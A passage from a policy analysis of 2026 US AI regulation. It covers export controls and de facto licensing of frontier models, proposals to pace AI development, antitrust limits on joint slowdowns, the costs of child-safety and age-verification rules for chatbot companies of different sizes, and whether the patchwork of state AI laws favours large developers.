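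Ball was soon proved largely right. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public until July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the controls, and that officials had no formal test or agreed threshold for deciding what was too dangerous.

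Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. By July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. Officials now influence what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. Adam Conner, who wrote that article, pointed out in Lawfare in October (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) that the administration still hadn't published its review framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation,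 a think tank with quite different politics, had already described the system as involuntary preapproval.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of this, though a court might yet limit the practice. According to Just Security, the administration couldn't impose a permit system without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, and courts would quickly stop an attempt. But officials can pressure a developer without a permit system. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the government can impose the same requirement through its own purchasing. A company that has just watched a rival lose two models to export controls is also unlikely to treat a request as optional.

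So far the system has held back the leading companies, contrary to the prediction that licensing protects them. Anthropic lost public access to its models for 19 days and OpenAI's broad launch waited about 12 days, while smaller developers carried on. The framework also leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the release limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

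The prediction could still come true later. A start-up that reaches the frontier will face the same review with less money and fewer contacts in Washington. Secrecy makes this worse, because a newcomer can't read the rules, while OpenAI can ask officials what they want. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a group led by the National Security Agency was responsible for the framework. Few start-ups have staff who are used to dealing with intelligence agencies.

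Discretion also lets officials favour one leading company over another. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. Observers had reason to wonder whether safety was the only motive for the June order, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Such favouritism would entrench whichever company the government liked, which might not be the leader.

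### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes slowing AI development by law. The government would test frontier models, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can supervise. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

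Parekh reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to AI capability, with safeguards in place before anyone moves past each limit.

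The power to block training has the same problem as the airline board, because "unacceptable risk" could mean almost anything. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the blocking power, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) he expects contested judgement calls even with such a process, because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. If he is right, a developer that officials already know and trust will have an advantage when the evidence is unclear.

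A rule with no discretion can favour the leaders too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to running models for outside customers, and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.

This rule would tie each company's research to its existing sales. A company whose customers keep 1 million chips busy could own about 1.43 million chips and use 71,000 of them for capability research. A challenger with enough customers to occupy 10,000 chips could use only about 700 for that research, even if investors had offered to pay for 100,000. The challenger could give away its service to raise its quota, or legislators could exempt small developers. Without such relief, the rule seems very effective at stopping anyone from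 catching up.

### Would a waiting period let followers catch up?

A waiting period could erase the leader's advantage or preserve it, depending on who has to wait. Suppose each developer needs six months to build a new generation of model, and the leader has just finished its second generation and the follower its first. A rule then prevents companies from using each new model in their research for 90 days. For simplicity, assume that research stops during the wait, so a generation takes nine months instead of six.

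The table gives the month in which each company finishes.

| Generation | No wait | Only the leader waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Leader 0, follower 6 | Leader 0, follower 6 | Leader 0, follower 9 |
| Third | Leader 6, follower 12 | Leader 9, follower 12 | Leader 9, follower 18 |
| Fourth | Leader 12, follower 18 | Leader 18, follower 18 | Leader 18, follower 27 |
| Lead at the fourth generation | 6 months | None | 9 months |

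If only the leader waits, the follower catches up after 18 months. If both wait, the follower stays one generation behind, and the lead grows from six months to nine because each generation takes longer. The leader could benefit from having the best model on the market for three months longer.

Amodei's wording could either protect the leader or help followers catch up. The wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", which might mean greater than the company's previous model or greater than any model already in use. Under the first reading, the leader and its followers would both have to wait. Under the second, only the first company to reach a new level would have to wait, which would give followers a real chance to catch up. Legislators who wanted to slow AI without protecting the leader should probably choose the second, though they would have to accept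 that followers racing to catch up would put more pressure on safety.

Research would continue during the wait, because a company could keep using its previous model. If it worked at half speed, a generation would take seven and a half months. A follower that didn't have to wait would then need 30 months to catch up instead of 18. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long repeated 60-day waits would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of only about four months across the whole field, because the older model that researchers could still use was only slightly worse. Such estimates depend heavily on guesses about how much AI will speed up research, but a wait probably changes the ranking less than the simple example suggests.

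Leads in the real industry are also often shorter than six months. According to Parekh, Amodei says that a few months at most usually separate the American developers from one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A developer three months ahead would lose its whole lead in one generation if it alone had to stop for 90 days.

Chinese developers would be followers that don't wait, since an American law couldn't bind them. They would gain on American companies, but perhaps more slowly than the table implies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. Slowing the leaders would also slow smaller American developers that train their models on a leader's answers.

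Under OpenAI's capability limits, a leader that reached a limit would have to stop until it had the required safeguards, while companies below the limit could keep improving. Followers would therefore catch up for a while, and several companies might end up with models of about the same ability. Overtaking the leader would be harder, because the company with the largest safety team would probably be the first to meet the conditions for moving on, and today that is unlikely to be a newcomer.

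### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, cites this competitive pressure as a reason for the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. A voluntary joint slowdown would require competitors to agree to hold back their products, which American antitrust law generally forbids. A law that applied to every frontier developer would solve the problem without such an agreement.

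On September 12, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the call within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia opposed it, according to Parekh. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

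Publicly endorsing the same idea is weak evidence of a deal, especially since the companies kept releasing stronger models through November. But the worry behind the lawsuit is reasonable. If the leading developers agreed to release fewer models, each could earn more from its existing models and spend less on training new ones. Subscribers would pay the same for a product that improved more slowly.

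An agreement to slow down might not keep newcomers out, because a company that hadn't signed could continue at full speed and take customers from those that had. The leaders would then have a strong reason to ask Congress to impose the slowdown on everyone else. If Congress did, the law would protect them much better than a private agreement.

Congress has considered both an antitrust exemption for AI companies and direct regulation of them. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that other Senate talks concerned a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026),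 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models. The draft would thus combine a safety duty with something close to a licence.

Most antitrust specialists who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Companies can get guidance through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive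 to make AI safe on their own.

One of the specialists also cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. An association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected that defence. An AI company that agreed with its rivals to delay a release would face a similar difficulty, because it would be asking a court to accept less competition in exchange for more safety.

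Guidance could distinguish cooperation that improves safety from cooperation that mainly protects market share. Developers can share methods for testing models or warn one another about an attack without agreeing on when to release anything. Fixing release dates or capability limits among themselves is much closer to what the engineers did. If the public needs such limits, the advantage of setting them by law is that officials and courts can examine the reasons, and companies outside the leading group can argue for different terms.

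## Who can afford child-safety and age-verification rules for chatbots?

Public anger has driven laws on how chatbots may treat children more than it has driven other AI laws. According to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, and Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, and Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Parents of both boys testified in the Senate in September 2025. That December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that had groomed children or encouraged them to hurt themselves.

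California named its second chatbot law after Raine. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate. Public anger doesn't explain all of the text, because the bill built on a ballot measure that OpenAI had proposed with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and then put on hold, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains.

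### What the laws ask of a small company

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. An operator needs a protocol for users who mention suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to block sexually explicit images. The law has no exemption for small operators, but most of these duties are cheap. The larger risk is a lawsuit, since an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

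The second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, takes effect in January 2027, with most duties starting that July. It gives operators three options, which *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains for companies that have to comply. An operator can check ages and keep children out, and then only has to publish a description of how it does so. It can check ages and let children in, which brings many further duties. Or it can skip the checks and treat every user as a child.

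Operators that admit children to their chatbots must meet a long list of requirements, which is expensive for a company with few staff. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), they must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also build parental controls and a crisis protocol, and test every two years whether children and parents can find the safety features. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot can't remember earlier conversations, and a child can chat for no more than two hours a day.

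Small operators get relief from only one of these duties. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an outside audit until 2032, while larger ones need their first by 2029 and another every two years. An earlier version of the bill, from June, required yearly audits. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, had objected that audits and yearly risk assessments would cost its members disproportionately.

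The audit exemption may matter less to existing small companies than to future ones. From 2032, a new operator of any size that admits children will need an audit before it opens its chatbot to the public, while companies already in the market will have had years of sales before their first audit. The rule will then resemble drug approval, except that the start-up must pay an auditor instead of waiting for an official's permission.

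New York's law, signed on October 28, bans 12 categories of chatbot behaviour towards minors, such as pretending to be human. Operators must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Fines can reach $25,000 per violation. The bill text published by the New York State Senate also covers individuals who control a company's compliance, so the founder of a small app could be personally responsible.

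A federal law could go further. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April 2026. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for some harmful chatbots, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The House version, on the government's GovInfo site, imposes its duties on "any person" who makes a chatbot available to Americans, regardless of size.

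The House has since passed a separate package of online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced its own proposals, including some on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. States were still acting without a federal law at the end of October.

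| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Age checks | Relief for small operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | None required | None |
| California Adam's Law | Takes effect in 2027 | Check everyone, or treat everyone as a child | No audits until 2032 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Passed, detailed rules in draft | Required | Covers any public conversational AI service |
| New York S9051 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Several methods | None reported |
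| GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee | Required | None in the House version's definition |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Required for pornography and some other harmful content | None from the basic duties |
| Australian industry codes | In force | Required for chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm content | Duties depend mainly on risk |

The British act covers chatbots less completely than the American laws do, because Parliament wrote it for search engines and services where users share content with one another. Its maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. A hobbyist therefore faces the same £18 million maximum as a mid-sized company, although the regulator should consider a service's size when setting a fine.

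### How a company finds out a user's age

The cheapest way to check ages is to use a signal from the user's phone or computer. From 2027, California will require operating systems to request a user's age during account setup and send each app the user's age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Eichen and Leong expect that for chatbots in apps, checking ages will mostly mean receiving this signal and attaching it to an account. The developer has to write some code but doesn't need to pay for each user or look at anyone's documents. The signal will be wrong if the parent or child enters the wrong age.

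The signal doesn't reliably cover people who open a chatbot in a web browser. For them, California's proposed rules allow identity documents, age estimates from a face photo, or cryptographic proofs that confirm someone is an adult without revealing anything else. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" doesn't count.

Identity documents are accurate, but not everyone has one, and collecting them attracts thieves. In 2025 hackers broke into a supplier to the chat service Discord and may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. New York requires operators to delete age data after the check. This limits the damage from a breach, but a company then can't keep the document as proof that it checked properly.

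Software that estimates age from a face needs no document, but it makes large errors near the age cutoff. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024, and the best were wrong by about three years on average. If errors average 3.1 years and follow a bell curve centered on the true age, someone who has just turned 17 would pass as an adult about 40% of the time. A company could cut that to about 2% by asking for more proof from everyone whose estimated age is under 25. But about 78% of 22-year-olds would then face a second check, which costs the company money and may drive them away.

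A company can also infer age from how people use its service. OpenAI began rolling out such a system for ChatGPT in January 2026. It uses signals such as the account's age and when the person is active, and applies teenage settings if the user seems to be under 18. Adults wrongly classified as teenagers can prove their age with a selfie or a document. This method works best for a company with millions of accounts and a long record of each one. A start-up has no record of its new users, so it would have to rely on other methods at first.

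### The cost at two sizes

The best-known price for age checks comes from the lawsuit over Texas's 2023 age-verification law for pornography sites. The federal district court cited a cost of at least $40,000 per 100,000 checks, or 40 cents each. That price is a few years old, and suppliers' prices vary by method, so it's a rough guide.

The table applies it to a chatbot with 100,000 users and one with 100 million. The other figures are invented. They assume that 80% of users come through an app that receives an age signal, that a company's own age-prediction system costs $5 million to build and leaves 10% of users needing a paid check, and that meeting the duties that come with admitting children costs $200,000 a year.

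| Expense | 100,000 users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to check everyone | $40,000 (40 cents per user) | $40 million (40 cents per user) |
| Pay to check only those without a signal | $8,000 (8 cents) | $8 million (8 cents) |
| Build an age-prediction system | $5 million ($50) | $9 million (9 cents) |
| Duties for admitting children | $200,000 ($2) | $200,000 (0.2 cents) |

A large company that buys checks from a supplier pays the same per user as a small one, unless it negotiates a discount. But it can replace most of this variable cost with a fixed one by building its own system. With these numbers, building saves money only for a service with more than about 14 million users. The signals from phones narrow the gap again, because they reduce the small company's cost to 8 cents without any investment of its own.

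The duties for admitting children are harder for a small company to afford than age checks. If 5% of users pay $10 a month, the small service earns $600,000 a year. Checking everyone's age would take about 7% of its revenue in the first year, while the duties for admitting children would take a third. If a tenth of its users are children and they pay as often as adults, they bring in $60,000 a year, so the first-year cost of admitting them would be more than three times the revenue from them.

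On the same assumptions, the large service would earn $60 million a year from children. Even if complying cost it 50 times as much as it cost the small company, it would have good reason to keep serving them. Adam's Law may therefore leave children's chatbots to the largest companies while small ones keep serving adults. The invented $200,000 compliance cost for the small company could be far too high, especially if the company can adapt a supplier's parental controls, but it would have to fall below $60,000 for the small service to profit from admitting children.

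Penalties push small companies in the same direction. California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 500 children could cost $2.5 million, or four years of the small service's revenue. Its owners might pay less by letting the company go bankrupt, but few people would start a business on those terms.

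A developer can avoid age checks by treating every user as a child. A homework tutor could probably still work with a two-hour limit and no memory of past conversations. A companion app would lose most of what its adult customers pay for, since it couldn't express romantic interest or encourage them to rely on it for emotional support.

### Which companies left?

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It did so after lawsuits and heavy criticism but before any of the new age-check duties applied, so the laws can't have been the main cause. OpenAI, Google and Meta kept their teenage users and added parental controls or other safeguards. This fits the prediction that smaller companies will stop serving children first, although Character.AI is not a very small company, and several families had blamed its chatbots for a death or a suicide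 attempt.

Nobody seems to have published a count of small companion apps that have closed or blocked users in a state because of chatbot laws. It is early to expect one, because the most expensive duties don't start until 2027. Older age-check laws for other online services give some idea of what could happen.

In July 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, blocked visitors from Britain because of the Online Safety Act. The volunteer who ran LFGSS, a London cycling forum, had announced plans to close it and roughly 300 smaller forums because of the legal risk. These examples can't show how common closures were, because a forum that complied and stayed open wouldn't make the news.

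Bluesky, a social network with a few dozen staff, responded differently to two age-verification laws. In August 2025 it blocked users in Mississippi, where the law required it to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for minors. It stayed in Britain, where it used an outside supplier to check ages and let people who declined a check keep using most of the site. The company was the same size in both cases, so the difference probably came from the rules. A law that requires checks only for risky features is much easier for a small company to accept than one that requires them before anyone can use the site.

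Companies that comply can also lose customers to ones that don't. Pornhub's owner said its traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80% after it started checking ages there. Some of those visitors surely went to sites that didn't check. Large companion apps could likewise lose teenagers to unregulated ones, much as authorised e-cigarettes lost sales to illegal imports.

### The case for covering small apps

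Start-ups would welcome an exemption for small companies, but a chatbot from a company of any size can hurt children. The attorneys general sent their letter to the makers of Chai, Nomi and Replika as well as to Google and OpenAI. A California Legislature bill analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide and refers to "thousands of knockoffs" of the leading ones. If only the largest companies had to check ages, a 13-year-old could switch to one of these apps in a few minutes.

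The published cases don't show whether small apps are safer. The Assembly committee lists eight cases in which families, lawsuits or investigators have linked a chatbot to violence or self-harm by young people. Six involve ChatGPT and two Character.AI. But a service with 1,000 times as many users would have 1,000 times as many cases if the risk per user were the same. Families are also more likely to sue a company that can pay. An app with 50,000 users could be ten times as dangerous per user as ChatGPT and still not appear on such a list.

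Some companion apps may be more dangerous than general chatbots because they are meant to make users attached to them. The committee describes apps that offer romantic or sexual features and send messages to draw users back. That seems a good reason to base the duties on what a chatbot does, as Australia mostly does, and to use company size only to decide what audits and paperwork to require.

Some objections to age checks have nothing to do with company size. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification was already ineffective on social media and that legislators should rely more on parental controls and narrow safeguards. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written against an earlier version of the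 New York bill, warns that poorer students could lose AI tools they use instead of private tutors. That worry is reasonable, because a small tutoring company with few paying customers is the kind that might exclude minors.

Legislators could help small developers without leaving children unprotected. The most useful step so far is a free age signal from the user's phone, which moves most of the cost of checking ages to Apple, Google and Microsoft. But it also makes small developers depend on companies that sell their own chatbots. California already lets a company use one risk assessment for several similar chatbots. It could go further and let small companies rely on a safety test that their model's supplier has already passed, as makers of generic drugs rely on the original trials.

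### A market for products

Child-safety rules mainly affect the market for model-based products that serve children. Adam's Law imposes no duties on a company that only publishes a model's weights, but it does cover a start-up that downloads the model and builds a friendly chatbot character with it.

A teenager who can no longer use a small companion app may switch to ChatGPT or Gemini. But some of the demand for companion apps will disappear, because Adam's Law also stops large companies from offering children the romance and flattery that attracted some of them to those apps.

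Much depends on whether general-purpose chatbots stay inside the legal definition. Eichen and Leong think California's definition probably covers some of them. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules so that some of their main products are exempt. If they succeeded, a small companion app would have duties that a much larger rival could avoid, even though both talked to the same children.

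These rules are unlikely to change how many companies train frontier models. At $9 million, the large service's age-prediction system would cost less than a tenth of the $140 million training run in the earlier example, and a company with 100 million users could easily pay for it. Character.AI once trained its own large models and might have become a frontier competitor, but it stopped in 2024, when its founders left for Google and training had become too expensive. California's first chatbot law took effect more than a year later.

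## Does a patchwork of US state AI laws favour large developers?

An online companion app reaches users in every state, so its maker has to follow the chatbot laws of California, New York, and any other state that passes one. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 14 new state chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. Critics call the result a patchwork and argue that it favours large developers, because following many laws at once takes a legal department, which start-ups don't have.

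### Whom do the laws bind?

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 99 the year before, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for companies. Brennen's centre at New York University counted 159 laws for the same year.

Counts for 2026 differ more. RiskTemplate's *State AI Laws Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that MultiState had found 1,561 bills by March. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the state legislatures' national association had found just over 800. MultiState counts broadly, including bills on study committees, education budgets and self-driving cars. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI. It found 210 in 2025, of which about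 20 had passed the legislature.

Most of the laws that passed in 2025 put no duty on a company that makes or uses AI.

| Main effect of the 2025 law | Number of laws |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio | 67 |
| Puts duties on private companies that develop or use AI | 28 |
| Requires nothing of anyone, as when it sets up a study group | 27 |
| Puts duties only on public agencies | 22 |

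MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) had sorted 26 of those 28 laws by November. Only California's SB 53 was aimed at frontier developers, and New York's law followed in December. Nine others mainly concerned makers of AI products, such as companion chatbots. The remaining 16 covered firms that use AI, and nearly all of those laws applied to just one industry each. Nebraska, for example, barred health insurers' reviewers from denying treatment based on an algorithm alone.

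The figure of 1,200 bills is therefore a poor measure of what a start-up has to do. A company selling software to dentists, for example, can ignore the rules on food delivery and rent-setting. Legislation has also slowed slightly. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states that had passed any fell from 39 to 29.

### Colorado's AI Act

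A single broad law can matter more to small firms than dozens of narrow ones. Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in 2024. Companies that used AI in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, had to guard against discrimination. They also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact. The act exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees from the programme and the assessments if they didn't train the system on their own data.

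None of this took effect. Legislators couldn't agree on how to narrow the act in 2025, so they postponed it to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then sued in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and the governor signed it on May 14 (FastDemocracy, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The lawsuit counts somewhat against the argument that such laws protect frontier developers, since xAI is one, though the act might still have hurt xAI less than a smaller rival.

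The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from January 2027. A firm must tell people before it uses AI to help decide about their job, loan, home or schooling. If the decision goes against them, the firm has 30 days to explain the AI's role. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". The firm must also keep records for three years.

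These duties are much cheaper than the old ones, but the new text has no exemption for small firms. The change therefore helps medium-sized firms most. The smallest firms were already exempt from the expensive parts of the 2024 act, and now they have to send the same notices as everyone else. That burden is probably bearable, because only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a firm will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

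Detailed rules could bring back some of the cost. Under a draft from October 2026, a firm would have to name every source of the personal data it used. It would also have 15 days to list every third party holding relevant data that it didn't have itself. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this would be especially hard for firms that make many decisions and have complicated supply chains. Those are mostly large firms. A landlord who uses one tenant-screening tool could copy most of this information from the supplier's documentation. Crenshaw also points out that Colorado hasn't published an estimate of what its rules will cost, which is a fair complaint for firms of any size.

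### What does each extra state cost?

The argument about the patchwork is that each state's law adds another fixed cost. Whether a company can bear the total depends on how much of the work it can reuse from state to state. If following one state's law costs F, and a share s of the work carries over to each further state, then following the laws of k states costs F × [1 + (k − 1)(1 − s)].

The table uses an invented F of $50,000 and 20 states.

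| Work that carries over | Total cost | Share of $2 million revenue | Share of $2 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | 50% | 0.05% |
| Half | $525,000 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 90% | $145,000 | 7% | 0.007% |

The large company is barely affected in any of the rows, but for the start-up, the overlap between state laws determines whether it is viable. The formula also shows that the exposed small firms are software start-ups that sell everywhere from their first day. A Denver landlord deals with one state, while a national chain deals with all 20, so among firms that only use AI, the patchwork can burden large ones more.

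Nobody seems to have measured F or s for state AI laws. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a press release for a trade association of technology companies, says that inconsistent definitions and enforcement standards can raise compliance costs, but gives no amount. The argument that state laws impose a crushing burden relies instead on a few often-repeated figures that need checking.

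### The PerceptIn case

Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026), two members of the law firm Dentons' regulatory risk team, open their commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* with the example of PerceptIn, a start-up that made small self-driving vehicles. They write that PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 to comply with America's AI regulations, that compliance cost more than $344,000 per deployment, and that the company has since gone out of business.

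Both numbers come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023). Wu was PerceptIn's chief operating officer and Liu its chief executive, so they knew the costs first-hand but also had a grievance. The two numbers measure different things. The $10,000 was the budget for dealing with regulators over one pilot project in a European city, based on 20 days of staff time. Every answer led to more questions, and the work took 400 days and cost $200,000. The $344,000 is the company's average compliance cost per deployment, compared with about $150,000 for research and development.

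None of the three cases that Wu and Liu describe took place in the United States. One was the European pilot. In China, PerceptIn spent $300,000 a year on a test site because the country had no testing standards at the time and the company had to invent its own. In Japan, it spent $500,000 over two years, largely on promotion to win officials' confidence. The sums for the three cases average $333,000, so they may account for much of the $344,000. Part of that spending is compliance only in a loose sense, because a careful maker of driverless vehicles would test them even if no regulator required it.

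An earlier paper, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (Wu and Liu, 2021), describes PerceptIn's experience in the United States. The company had to negotiate with each city separately, and its test data from California gave it no advantage when it applied for a permit in Indiana. In Japan, by contrast, approval from the national ministry took more than a year, but the company then didn't have to repeat the initial certification at its next site. Across all its markets, regulatory work took 42% of its annual budget.

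PerceptIn's experience is decent evidence that a small company suffers when every jurisdiction requires its own permission and none accepts another's tests. It tells us little about state AI laws, because hardly any of them require permission. Colorado's law requires an employer to send notices, but the employer can use the software in the meantime. PerceptIn's experience would become more relevant if states began to require approvals or audits before a product went on sale, as California will from 2032 for new chatbots that children can use.

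Wu and Liu found that moving to another Chinese city meant starting the whole process from zero. This undercuts the contrast that Richardson and Tanenblatt draw between America's patchwork and China, where they say companies work under one national framework. Thomas's evidence also undercuts Wu and Liu's proposed remedy, an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because it indicates that the FDA's approval rules badly hurt small American drug makers.

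As for PerceptIn's closure, Richardson and Tanenblatt don't say what caused it. Self-driving vehicles have bankrupted companies with far more money.

### From a 13% margin to −7%

The same commentary credits Harvard Kennedy School researchers with a model in which a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. This model is also from the 2023 PerceptIn paper, which Liu and Wu wrote as executives of the company, though Liu has a degree from Harvard.

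This is a worked example with assumed figures. A start-up with $2 million in revenue keeps 23 cents of each dollar after production, other expenses and the compliance costs that grow with sales. Its fixed compliance cost comes out of that 23%. At first this cost is $200,000, or 10% of revenue, which leaves a profit margin of 13%. When it triples to $600,000, or 30% of revenue, the margin falls to −7%. The same increase lowers the margin of a "tech giant" with $20 million in revenue only from 22% to 20%.

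The arithmetic is right and illustrates the same point as the table above. But it doesn't show whether state AI laws add $400,000 to anyone's costs, because Wu and Liu assumed that amount. The result is also sensitive to the start-up's size. With the higher cost, the start-up would break even at about $2.6 million in revenue, so a company growing quickly would be profitable again within months.

Richardson and Tanenblatt offer one American figure that could fill the gap. They write, without naming a source, that California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. The amount is believable, since the official estimate for a first risk assessment under those rules is $17,760 at a consultant's rate. However, the $16,000 figure covers privacy and security rules, which apply to many businesses with no AI.

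Even if one state's AI law cost the model start-up $16,000, its margin would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. The company would need to follow 25 such laws, with no overlap between them, before its costs rose by the $400,000 in the model. That is possible in the long run, but it is far from the situation in 2026.

The commentary's remaining number is an "industry estimate" that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. It probably comes from a study for the European Commission, cited by Wu and Liu, which estimated that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost €29,277 a year for a product that cost €170,000 to develop. Wu and Liu thought that estimate was far too low, but it, too, is not about US state laws.

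### Can a company comply once?

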